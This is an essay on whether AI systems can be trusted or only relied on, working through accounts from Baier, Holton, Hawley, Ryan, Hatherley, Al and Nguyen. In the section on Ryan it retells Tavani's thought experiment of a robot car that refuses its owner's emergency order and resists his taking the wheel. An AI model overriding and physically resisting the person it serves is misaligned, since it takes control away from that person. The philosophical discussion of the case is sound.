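# Can AI Be Trusted, or Only Relied On? The Conceptual Debate and the Evidence from Ordinary Language

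## Trust, reliance and the dispute over AI

Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence "I trust the AI" makes sense. Some consider it ordinary English, no stranger than "I trust my doctor". Others consider it confused, because people can trust other people but can only rely on things, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The disagreement began in moral philosophy and has since spread to psychology, computer science and technology policy, where "trust in AI" is now a common phrase.

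Those who find "I trust the AI" an ordinary sentence can point to several things a speaker might mean by it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, lists some of them. The speaker may think that the AI performs competently, or may be ready to rely on it when in doubt. In a richer sense, the speaker may mean that the AI is sincere or in some way good, as one might say of a friend. Or the speaker may simply use the AI and act on its output. The review also mentions a study whose participants found "I trust the AI" natural, but not "I trust the moon". It contrasts this with two slogans from the other camp, that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense" and that "people trust people, not technology".

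The two camps disagree about whether depending on a machine can ever amount to trusting it. Neither denies that people depend on AI systems or that some are more dependable than others.

### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

Both sides of the dispute agree about reliance. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the definition that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave in 2020, under which to rely on X to do something is "to act on the supposition that X will" do it, where X is a person, an artefact or a natural process. Ferrario's examples include a traveller who relies on the ticket seller to process a ticket before the train leaves, a hungry person who relies on the microwave door to open after two minutes, and a sailor who relies on the tide to peak at half past eight.

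In a 1994 paper on deciding to trust, which Ferrario also quotes, Richard Holton held that someone can rely on an event without believing that it will happen. They need only "work around the supposition that it will", and a supposition is weaker than a belief. For example, a walker who doubts that a footbridge is safe but crosses it because there is no other way home still relies on it. Goldberg allows that people can also rely on something without noticing that they do, as most of us rely on chairs. Reliance does not require the thing relied on to be aware of anything either.

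By this definition, people rely on AI systems. A doctor who treats a patient based on the label a program assigns to a scan acts on the supposition that the label is right. The doctor could instead have relied on a colleague, or on nobody else.

Most philosophers who write about trust accept some version of the view, as Katherine Hawley put it in 2014, that trust involves "reliance, plus some extra factor". On this view, trust always includes reliance, but a great deal of reliance falls short of trust. Proposals for the extra factor include the goodwill that the one who trusts (the trustor) expects from the one trusted (the trustee), and a commitment on the trustee's part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the controversy is mostly about why the trustor counts on the trustee to be willing, and not merely able, to do what they are trusted to do.

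If trust is reliance plus an extra factor, only that factor can rule out trust in machines, since one can rely on anything. If the factor is something that only a being with motives, commitments or responsibilities could have, a person can trust an AI system only if the system is such a being. Those who call trust in AI nonsense think that it isn't. But if the factor lies wholly in the trustor, as a settled habit of not checking up would, a person could trust a machine as easily as they could trust a neighbour.

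We also usually trust somebody to do something in particular. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water the plants but not to look after your daughter. Likewise, "I trust the AI" is short for a longer sentence, such as "I trust the AI to transcribe this meeting" or "I trust the AI to translate this letter". The fact that a system is good at one job and hopeless at another is therefore no objection to the idea of trusting AI, since the same is true of neighbours.

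Some philosophers reject the formula. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is just to rely on them because the risk of doing so looks low. Critics object that these views lose the distinction between trust and mere reliance. If the views were right, there would be no dispute over whether AI can be trusted, since people regularly judge the risks of relying on machines.

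*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* disagrees with the formula in a different way, by separating trust and reliance more sharply. It argues that we can rely on somebody because relying is worthwhile, but we cannot trust for that reason. Someone could pay me to leave my house keys with a stranger, but the money would not make me trust the stranger. The paper concludes that trust is a belief rather than a kind of reliance. We hold this belief from the stance we take towards people when we deal with them as people, and it gives us grounds for relying on them. A philosopher who accepts this rejects the formula but still has good reason to ask whether anyone can take that stance towards a machine.

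### The rope, the hand and the betrayal test

Holton's best-known example is meant to show that trust differs from mere reliance. As the philosopher Alberto Giubilini retells it in a blog post on AI, a climber near the top of a rock can either grab a rope or take a friend's hand. The climber may have grounds for thinking the two equally reliable, but taking the hand is a different act, and the climber has reasons for it that do not apply to the rope. A friend who offers a hand and then makes no effort to pull has let the climber down, whereas if the rope gives way, the climber has had bad luck or made a poor judgement.

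The example holds reliability fixed, so any remaining difference between the rope and the friend cannot be one of reliability. Giubilini groups AI with the rope. He grants that AI is far more sophisticated technology, but says a rope is sophisticated enough for the climber's purposes. He adds that one might use physics to calculate whether the rope will hold, and perhaps even whether the friend's muscles are strong enough, but that no calculation will show whether the friend will be willing to make the effort.

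The idea that failure means something different for trust than for reliance comes from Annette Baier. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy, and the modern debate largely starts from that article. People who trust, Baier wrote, are open to being "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Baier's example of mere reliance is Kant's neighbours, who used the philosopher's regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if Kant had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. Later writers have drawn from such remarks what can be called the betrayal test, on which we trust, and do not merely rely, when feeling betrayed would be a fitting response to failure. An alarm clock that breaks fails the test, as does Hawley's example of a shelf that drops a vase.

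People as well as things can be merely relied on, so the test does not separate the two. Kant's neighbours only relied on him. Baier's comedian, advertiser and blackmailer all need other people to react in particular ways, but none of them is thereby trusting anybody. Customers may go on buying food from the only local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, because they have to eat; as Baier says, we can rely where we no longer trust. Baier's examples do not establish the converse claim made about AI, that mere reliance is all there can be where there is no human being or anything sufficiently like one.

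Giubilini argues that feeling betrayed by someone means holding them responsible for what they did, which we can do only with beings that are autonomous and conscious in the relevant way, and tools are neither. The argument concerns when it is fitting to feel betrayed, so experiments showing that people do feel betrayed by machines would not refute it.

The test has a weakness even among human beings. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting the worst, hoping that this show of confidence will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the teenager throws a party, "betrayal" seems too strong a word for something the parents half expected, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the case as a possible exception.

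The betrayal test vividly marks the difference between trust and reliance, but it does not settle whether AI can be trusted. Someone who thinks people can trust a machine may also think a machine can let them down, and the test by itself cannot show that this person is wrong. That requires an account of what makes betrayal a fitting response. Baier's answer is that the trustor was depending on the other's goodwill, which is a theory of what trust adds to reliance.

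### "Trustworthy AI" and Metzinger's objection

Philosophers developed these accounts to describe relations between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia still treats trust between people as the paradigm, and reports that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions or robots only if such trust shares important features with the interpersonal kind. The question had little importance outside philosophy until governments began using the vocabulary of trust.

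On 8 April 2019 an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI should comply with the law, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust both technically and in its social setting. These are standards for a system and its makers, and none of them requires the system to have motives.

Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at Mainz and one of the group's 52 members, objected in public that same week. He had worked on the text for nine months. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion piece for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on its subject. In a passage extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual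 nonsense" and wrote: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)."

Metzinger makes a political charge as well as a conceptual one. He argues that talk of trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, and that ethics is used to make an investment strategy look good. Either charge could be true without the other, since people can use a coherent phrase as marketing or an incoherent one with nothing to sell.

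Metzinger's reason, given next to the word "nonsense", is that an untrustworthy company or government would use good, robust AI to behave unethically to greater effect. This is a fair warning that certifying a machine does not certify its owner, but it does not show that the machine itself cannot be called trustworthy. An honest courier may unknowingly carry parcels for a crooked firm, and serve it better than a thieving one would, but couriers can still be trustworthy. The claim that AI is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy has to rest instead on philosophers' accounts of trust. The abstract of *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection of several AI ethicists to these accounts and to the premise that trust involves a human quality that technologies lack.

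The phrase "Trustworthy AI" remains in use despite this objection. According to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), policy makers around the world had settled on it as a goal by April 2026 without wide agreement on what it means.

### The definition psychologists use

Researchers who study how people work with machines had by then spoken of trust in machines for decades without considering the phrase nonsensical. The definition they cite most often, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is that trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Their use of "agent" does not concede Metzinger's point, because they define an agent as another person or a piece of automation, such as an autopilot, that actively does things in the world on somebody's behalf.

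Lee and See open with pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who, conversely, rejected automatic controls that would have helped them. The practical problem is to get people to depend on automation when, and only when, it deserves it. Lee and See therefore need a state of mind that explains behaviour, so they treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it helps explain. An operator can trust a system and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

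Lee and See's definition fits machines easily because it leaves out moral obligations. Some of the earlier definitions they surveyed would not have fitted, such as the sociologist Bernard Barber's definition of trust as an expectation that others have moral obligations to put our interests above their own. Barber also defined trust as an expectation of technically competent performance. Because Lee and See left the moral obligations out, their definition's success in the laboratory cannot refute Metzinger, who could reply that they have measured confidence in a machine's performance and mislabelled it trust. Lee and See could answer that the pilots' confidence guided their actions much as confidence in a human co-pilot would have, and that this is what the word is for. More facts about the Airbus would not settle the dispute, because both sides could agree on everything that happened in the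 cockpit, including what the pilots were thinking, and still disagree over whether to call it trust.

### Whether trust makes sense, whether it exists and whether it is deserved

People who argue about trust in AI are often asking different questions. Some ask whether trusting an AI system makes sense, others whether people do trust AI, and others whether they should. Giubilini points out that "we cannot trust AI" is ambiguous in this way. It may mean that the systems get too much wrong, in which case distrust is the right attitude. Or it may mean that trust is not an attitude one can have towards a tool, in which case distrust is as misplaced as trust. Metzinger and his opponents disagree about whether trusting AI makes sense, and answers to the other two questions do not settle their dispute.

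Even if the philosophers are right, Everett and colleagues say, whether people treat AI systems as social agents they can trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. It is not always clear, however, whether the evidence is about trust. Some questionnaires ask respondents both whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable, then combine the answers into a single score. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Whether they trusted the AI less depends on whether trust is defined by what people say or by what they do.

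Whether people should trust AI is also a poor guide to whether they can. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, since people may not trust a system that deserves it, or may trust one that does not. But a good record shows only that a system is reliable, and Holton's rope can be very reliable and still be something people only rely on. A bad record doesn't show that trust is impossible either. Nobody should trust a known swindler with their savings, but the idea of trusting swindlers makes sense, and their victims do trust them.

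Facts about what people do may still bear indirectly on the dispute, because the way competent speakers use the common word "trust" is at least some evidence of what it means. If they accept "I trust the AI" and reject "I trust the moon", a philosopher who calls both nonsense needs to explain why speakers treat them differently. How much explanation is needed depends on whether the philosopher is describing the common word or defining a narrower notion with the same name.

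## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Philosophers who say that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it mostly argue from theories of trust between people. These theories are agent-centred, meaning that they require the trustee to be an agent with motives, commitments or responsibilities. They disagree about which of these the trustor must expect. The disagreement matters for AI because something can have some of these features without the others; a company, for example, has obligations but no feelings.

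### Goodwill and encapsulated interest

According to Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us. Relying on their other motives, even dependable ones, is not trust. Suppose that after the poisonings the local shop hires security guards. Customers can then rely on one another to leave the food alone because everybody is afraid of the guards, but this does not mean they trust one another. We can also trust and merely rely on the same person. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoners out, and also trust the shopkeeper to want customers to be safe. On this account, when we trust people we accept being vulnerable to their possible ill will, but we do not expect it.

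Karen Jones added a condition in a 1996 article. For Jones, the trustor is optimistic about the trustee's goodwill and competence, and also expects the thought "she is counting on me" to move the trustee directly. *Demoralising Trust*, which defends a rival theory, gives the example of trusting a friend to babysit, where we expect the friend's goodwill towards us to be enough reason for them to look after the child. Opponents of the phrase "trustworthy AI" often cite Jones's article, but the conclusion that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from it does not fully support them: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Jones rules out trusting machinery but allows for trusting artificial agents. This leaves open which of the two an AI system is.

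On Russell Hardin's account, I trust you to look after my vase if I think you have taken my interest in it into your own interests because you want to keep up your relationship with me. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. You need not be fond of me, but you must take my interests into account "because they are mine". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes Hardin on machines: "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". Hardin held to this even for an automaton programmed to find out and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. The words "in our usual sense" make this partly a claim about ordinary usage, so other English speakers can disagree with it.

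Katherine Hawley objected that Hardin's account has trouble explaining distrust. According to *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, her objection is that the obvious way to define distrust on Hardin's model is as not relying on someone while thinking poorly of their motives, but we often don't rely on people for reasons unrelated to distrust. Garcia Martinez (2021), in *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, gives the example of not relying on one's friends to buy champagne five days a week. Those friends have presumably not made anyone else's taste for champagne an interest of their own, yet it would be strange to say that we distrust them.

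### The confidence trickster

Goodwill accounts also have trouble with con artists, a problem Holton discussed in 1994. Suppose a man at a railway station falsely tells a stranger that he has lost his wallet and needs the fare home. He relies on her goodwill and expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. He therefore seems to meet Jones's definition, but he is exploiting the stranger, not trusting her, so relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust.

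Holton and others reply by building the betrayal test into the definition of trust. If the stranger sees through the story and walks on, the trickster may be annoyed, but he has no grounds to feel betrayed. This gives the right answer about the trickster but doesn't explain why betrayal would be out of place. *Demoralising Trust* sets out two explanations. Carolyn McLeod's is that trustors expect moral integrity, so they see a let-down as a moral failure. Philip Nickel's is that the trustor believes the trustee has a moral obligation to act and will be moved by it. Other philosophers trace the obligation to the relationship between the two people, or to the act of entrusting itself. The trustor must believe that the obligation is real, not just that the trustee feels one, because a shrewd trickster may well count on the stranger to feel obligated.

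Nickel's theory is a normative-expectation account of trust. We expect rain in the sense that we predict it, but when we expect a friend to keep a secret, we also think the friend ought to keep it and would blame them if they did not.

The trickster example shows that someone can count on another person's goodwill without trusting them, so counting on goodwill is not sufficient for trust. This doesn't help show that we can trust machines, because the case against trusting AI requires only that something like counting on goodwill be necessary. Basing trust on obligation instead of goodwill does change the reason for excluding machines. On Jones's account they can't be trusted because they lack feeling, and on Nickel's because they lack responsibility.

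### Commitment, and trust without reliance

Obligation may be too strong a requirement for trust. According to *Demoralising Trust*, we trust colleagues to do a good job without judging their morals, and we trust those closest to us to do more than morality demands. People can also let us down in ways that hurt as much as betrayal, even when they have done nothing wrong. The paper proposes that trustors expect the trustee to be moved by some commitment, which may be to a goal, a project or another person and need not be moral.

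Hawley's better-known commitment account leaves out motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. In Hawley's example, a colleague always brings too much lunch to work by mistake, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague for lunch, but you do not trust them for it, because they have made no commitment to feed you. If the two of you start eating together regularly, and you say you are looking forward to tomorrow's meal, the colleague may acquire a commitment, and you could reasonably expect an apology if there is no food for you. A shelf that gives way under a vase had no commitment to hold it, so anger at the shelf is out of place.

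Commitments can be tacit. As Garcia Martinez explains, a best friend who never promised to stand by you can still betray you by not turning up. Even answering a question can create a commitment, since someone who tells you whether there is beer in the fridge has committed to telling the truth about it. On the commitment account, then, the question is whether a chatbot commits to anything by answering, or whether only the company that runs it does.

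*Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (Kelsall, 2024) keeps the commitment condition in Hawley's definition of trust but drops the reliance condition. In one example, Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks her friends Tom and Anna are equally competent and willing. She asks Tom because he lives closer. Sarah does not rely on Anna, so on Hawley's definition she does not trust her with the cat. Yet she could truthfully tell Anna, "It's not that I don't trust you, Tom is just closer." In another example, a regulator has to treat three organisations alike. One of them is untrustworthy, so the regulator imposes tight rules on all three, but it can still trust the other two.

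Kelsall concludes that to trust people is to believe that they would keep a commitment if we relied on them to keep it. Kelsall calls actually relying on someone to keep a commitment "trusting reliance", and thinks that most philosophers have mistaken it for trust.

One objection to this comes from therapeutic trust. In Kelsall's example, Sam's wife Susan has had an affair. They decide to stay together, and Sam refrains from checking up on her despite serious doubts. Victoria McGeer regards relying on someone in the face of doubt as an especially substantial kind of trust. Kelsall replies that this gets the order of events wrong, because it implies that Sam trusts Susan most just after the affair, when he doubts her most. Kelsall also cites studies of couples after infidelity, in which the injured partners often said they had stayed for the family or out of hope rather than trust, and took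 their remaining suspicions as a sign that their trust had not fully returned. Because these studies draw on how people describe their own trust, they are more relevant to the word's meaning than philosophers' intuitions about an invented couple.

Another objection is that nobody can betray us if all we have done is hold a belief about them. Kelsall accepts this but argues that people can betray our trusting reliance on them. In a trust fall, a nervous player may fall backwards without believing that anyone will catch them, but if the catchers step aside, they have still betrayed the player.

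A defender of the reliance view could reply that Sarah, in the cat-sitter case, is ready to rely on Anna, and that perhaps this readiness is all the reliance trust requires. Either way, the case shows that trusting a thing is separate from using it. An office worker who uses an AI system because the employer insists on it need not trust it, and someone who has no use for the system might still trust it, if it is the sort of thing one can trust. Kelsall's account does not make machines easier to trust, since they would still need to have commitments to keep. But it weakens the betrayal test, because the falling player can be betrayed without having trusted anybody.

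### Ryan's argument about AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these theories to AI most systematically. It disputes the European expert group's claim that not only the people and organisations behind AI but also the technology itself can be worthy of trust. The argument concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, because Ryan regarded AI with general human abilities as speculative. It starts with three accounts of trust, which together contain five components. On the rational account, to trust someone is to make a calculated prediction that they will do something. On the affective account, which is Baier's and Jones's, the trustor counts on the trustee's goodwill. On the normative account, the trustor counts on the trustee to do what they ought to do.

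| Component of trust | Rational | Affective | Normative | Does AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent to do it | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| The trustor's vulnerability to the trustee | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
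| A motive on the trustee's part | Any or none | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan illustrates the first two components of trust, confidence and competence, with a friend who announces that he will climb Everest. If the friend is always making plans and dropping them, we have no confidence in him and cannot trust him to do it. If his enthusiasm gives us confidence but he is plainly unfit for the climb, we still cannot trust him, because we do not believe he is competent. AI can satisfy both conditions. Half the respondents in a survey of 1,000 Americans said they feared AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. A system that does its task badly today may also do it well later. People can also be vulnerable when they rely on AI, and a passenger in a self-driving car is highly vulnerable.

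AI fails the fourth condition because it cannot betray us. If a computer will not start, a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the sofa, Ryan says, the most we can justly feel is disappointment. The hardest case for this claim is a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, in which a self-driving car has a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani urgently needs to get his wife to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and it resists when he tries to take the wheel. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, because the robot's software did not leave it free to do anything else. Ryan agrees and calls this misplaced trust.

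On the affective account, a trustee must be able to care. A friend should keep your secret because they care about you, and a partner should stay faithful because infidelity would hurt you, not to avoid having to find a new flat. Engineers may program a machine to have motivational states or to imitate emotional reactions, but in Ryan's view it feels nothing and does not care about what it does.

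The normative account requires a trustee whom we can blame. The trustee must understand what the trustor expects and be free to break trust for good reason. For example, if a friend swears you to secrecy and then reveals that he is holding a politician captive in his basement, you should call the police. Ryan considers the argument that it would be unfair to blame the makers of learning machines for what the machines do, because the makers cannot control them. He replies that companies answer for their products, and that a carmaker could not excuse a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but a weaker reason to think the car is not responsible, because blaming one party does not generally excuse another. The claim that AI does not meet the normative account's requirements has to rest on the machine's inability to understand and answer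 for what it does, which Ryan mostly takes as given.

Ryan also rejects the argument that we can trust AI as part of a larger whole. Buechner and Tavani had argued that we can trust networks of people and machines, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan answers that users trust the company and its staff, and merely rely on the website and its algorithms. He uses one of their own examples to argue that trust in a whole need not be trust in its parts: a passenger who gets bad service may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. He is right about this, but it does not show that we cannot trust the parts, since a passenger can trust both the airline and the pilot.

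That leaves the rational account, which AI fully meets. Ryan says this is an account of reliance, not trust, and concludes that people working on AI ethics should replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI."

### A patient, a burglar and the sunrise

Hatherley reached the same conclusion about medicine, also in 2020, and was clearer about what would be lost. The argument begins by comparing Stan, who relies on someone without trusting her, with Brendan, who relies on his doctor and also trusts her. Stan is a thief who has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and he relies on her doing so again so that he can burgle her house. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and goes to Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will be able to help.

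Hatherley explains the difference between trust and reliance using the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hardin, and the idea that trusting people places them under an obligation. Trust does not always create an obligation, since a dermatologist is not obliged to take out a friend's wisdom teeth just because the friend trusts them to do it. But doctors are obliged to carry out the tasks that patients properly entrust to them. An AI system meets none of these conditions for trust. It has no goodwill towards the patient and no motives at all, and if its wrong diagnosis led to a death, we would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

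If doctors use AI as one more instrument, like a stethoscope, patients will go on trusting the doctor who interprets it. But if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will come to depend on something they cannot trust. Patients might then get more accurate treatment but lose some of the relationship that Brendan has with Dr Smith. This worry does not depend on any view about the word "trust", since someone who says "I trust the diagnostic program" can agree that Brendan would miss Dr Smith.

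Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise in the east. We are supremely confident that it will, but we do not trust the sun in any familiar sense. This is a strict view, since it puts a diagnostic program in the same class as a sunrise. Speakers who accept "I trust the AI" but balk at "I trust the moon" evidently class the two differently. One difference is that somebody built the program to do a job for us. Hatherley would reply that this is a fact about the builders and gives the program no more agency than the sun.

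### Al's argument from the function of trust

Ryan and Hatherley judge AI by theories of trust between people, but someone might ask why those theories should set the standard. Al (2023) responds to this objection in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*. Al also responds to the objections that some people do experience trust in AI and that we trust animals and institutions, which are not human either. Al uses a genealogical method, which explains a concept by the need it serves. According to Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, whose work Al draws on, trust and trustworthiness help us cope with the vulnerability that comes from depending on others.

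In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al argues that a trustee must be able to respond to being trusted, and that narrow AI cannot. Trusting a friend with a secret lets the friend know that you are counting on them. This gives a trustworthy friend an extra reason to keep quiet, so trusting them makes it safer to depend on them. Trusting a car, however, does not make it less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Similarly, blame may change how a friend behaves, but it does not change the route that Google Maps picks.

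This test admits more trustees than Ryan's does. Al thinks we can trust a dog, provided it responds to our trust and does not simply perform on command like a talking parrot, whereas Ryan puts the dog that wrecked the sofa in the same class as the computer and the lift. Al also thinks we can trust a hospital through its staff. Consistently with this test, Al holds that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it gave perfect care.

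Al's argument gives a reason for the standard instead of just reporting how philosophers have defined trust, and it does not depend on whether machines have feelings or can be blamed. Its weak point is the claim that trust works by giving the trustee a reason. Baier noted that we can trust people who don't know we are trusting them. For example, we trust strangers in deserted library stacks to be looking for books, not victims. Al could reply that these strangers would be able to respond to our trust if they knew about it. But trust in the library would still serve some purpose other than giving anyone a reason, and some such purposes, perhaps including letting us stop checking, may extend to machines.

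### The shared argument, premise by premise

Despite their differences, Ryan, Hatherley and Al share an argument:

1. Trusting something to do a task is not the same as merely relying on it to do the task.
2. What sets trust apart is an expectation about the trustee, such as that it has goodwill or a commitment, that it will do what it ought to do, that it has taken our interests into its own, or that it can respond to being trusted.
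3. It makes sense to have this expectation only of something that could meet it.
4. AI systems could not meet it.
5. So it does not make sense to trust AI systems, although we can rely on them.

The argument depends on its third premise, which usually goes unstated. Children sometimes tell secrets to a teddy bear, confident that it is on their side. The bear has no goodwill, but the child still expects goodwill from it. Without the third premise, the argument shows only that everyone who trusts an AI system is making a mistake, not that nobody trusts one. Ryan wavers between these two conclusions, saying both that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted and that people who trust it have misplaced their trust. The second is more plausible, but it is weaker than Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense", since misplaced trust is still trust.

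Each of the main opposing positions denies one premise. Risk-assessment theorists, who equate trust with low-risk reliance, deny the first. Philosophers who think trust needs no agent deny the second, since they place the extra factor in the trustor. According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh denies the third, because he holds that whether AI has the capacity to be trusted does not matter if the trustor takes it for a kind of social partner. Those who regard AI systems as agents deny the fourth. According to *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Margit Sutrop thinks we should speak of reliance on AI built for specific tasks, but could trust a human-like AI directly.

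Philosophers who think that "trust" has several senses can accept the argument for one sense and reject the first or second premise for another. Chen (2021) gives them some support in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, arguing that a theory of trust for AI has to cover the many forms that both trust and AI take, which a single extra factor may be unable to do. Kelsall accepts every premise, because if trust is a belief about whether someone would keep a commitment, it differs from reliance and requires a trustee who can have commitments.

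### Is the rational account a theory of trust?

AI meets every requirement of the rational account, so Ryan's whole argument depends on the claim that this account describes only reliance. Ryan gives three reasons for the claim, some better than others.

The first is an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they do not find him trustworthy. The rational account bases trust only on past conduct, so it implies that they can trust him. This is a real argument, since it tests the theory against a case. A rational theorist could reply that the women trust him to behave at work while he faces legal sanctions, which does not mean they trust his character. The example also does not apply easily to machines. The women think badly of the employer because he could have had decent motives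 and lacks them. People do not think badly of a lift for lacking such motives, and Ryan himself says that we need not distrust AI.

The second reason comes from Onora O'Neill. We make peace treaties with people who have broken their word, and we sometimes trust people whose record is poor. Competent judges with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they need not agree about whether to trust them. This counts strongly against treating trust as a prediction from past performance, but it doesn't establish what trust is instead. If the extra factor is the trustor's willingness to go beyond the evidence, people can go beyond the evidence about a machine as well as about a former enemy. O'Neill's point supports the first premise of the shared argument but not the second.

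Ryan's third reason is that reliance can end only in disappointment, whereas trust can end in betrayal. Ryan argues that the rational account has no place for betrayal and so must be about reliance. This does rule out the rational account by definition, because rational theorists have never agreed that betrayal is what distinguishes trust from reliance and would want a reason to accept it. Ryan adds that the rational account ignores the trustee's motives, but whether trust depends on motives is the point in dispute. Ryan's own list of components had allowed that one can trust without caring about motives.

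Linguistic evidence supports separating trust from reliance without assuming anything about betrayal. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton, whom Kelsall quotes, point out that "OK, I trust you. You can look after Tibby the cat" is good English, but "OK, I rely on you. You can look after Tibby the cat" is not. Trust can be our reason for relying on someone, but reliance can't be a reason for itself. The same contrast holds for machines. "OK, I trust the satnav. You can put the map away" is also good English, and replacing "trust" with "rely on" makes it just as odd. So the evidence shows that trust differs from reliance, but not that trust applies only to people.

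A philosopher can also accept Ryan's distinction and still hold that the rational account describes a kind of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Faulkner, who distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust and counts both as trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with the belief that the trustee will come through, and its failure warrants only disappointment. Affective trust includes the thought that the trustee ought to come through and will do so for that reason, and only this kind can end in betrayal. Viehoff (2023) observes that people say they do not trust a vacuum robot to clean properly, or wonder before a run whether they can trust their phone's battery. On Faulkner's view, the runner is asking a sensible question about predictive trust, whereas on Ryan's, the runner's trust would be misplaced even if the battery lasted the whole run.

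## The view that trust does not need an agent

Some philosophers think that a runner who wonders whether to trust a phone battery is using the word "trust" correctly, even though the runner isn't considering the battery's motives. On their non-agential accounts, trust differs from mere reliance in how the trustor relies, so people can trust ropes, floors and computer programs without supposing that any of them has a mind. Such an account needs to identify a factor that distinguishes trust from mere reliance without requiring anything of the trustee.

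### Nguyen's unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. We can take this attitude towards objects as well as people. One of Nguyen's examples is the ground, which we rely on whenever we walk. We trust it on a pavement, where we walk along thinking of other things, but not on a muddy field full of gopher holes, where we look before every step.

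The idea draws on Holton's work on willpower. For Holton, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Someone who resolves to get up at six intends to get up then and not to reconsider when the alarm rings. Nguyen thinks trust has a similar structure, with dispositions instead of intentions. The trustor tends to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and to turn away questions about whether to keep accepting this. Both tendencies can be stronger or weaker, so trust comes in degrees.

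You can trust something and still have questions about it. A climber may look hard into a rope's history before deciding to trust it, because the account describes the climber's resulting state, not how the climber reached it. If you have good reason to think that a friend who knows a great deal about films has got one casting credit wrong, you can question that claim and still take the friend's word on the next. Nguyen also imagines Esi, a scientist who studies how memory fails and suspects that her own does too. She still trusts her memory of when her doctor's appointment is, as long as she acts on it without hesitation.

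On this account, to distrust something is to have an actively questioning attitude towards it. In the neutral state between trust and distrust, we neither look for trouble nor resist noticing it. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy ground and is neutral about most hiking paths.

The main argument for the account comes from cases in which trust changes but reliance does not. After a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and had the same opinion of their goodwill, but could no longer stop worrying about them. This is hard to explain if trust is a belief about the trustee, because Nguyen lost the trust but kept the belief. Jones, who treats trust as a kind of optimism about the trustee's goodwill, could reply that the collision destroyed Nguyen's optimism but not the belief. But that reply does not explain how climbers can trust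 their ropes, which have no goodwill.

Beginning climbers often know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and halfway up a wall they already depend on the rope for their lives, yet they cannot stop worrying about it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. By then, Nguyen says, they trust the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Holton used a climber to distinguish a rope from a friend's hand, while Nguyen uses climbers to distinguish depending on the same rope with and without worrying about it.

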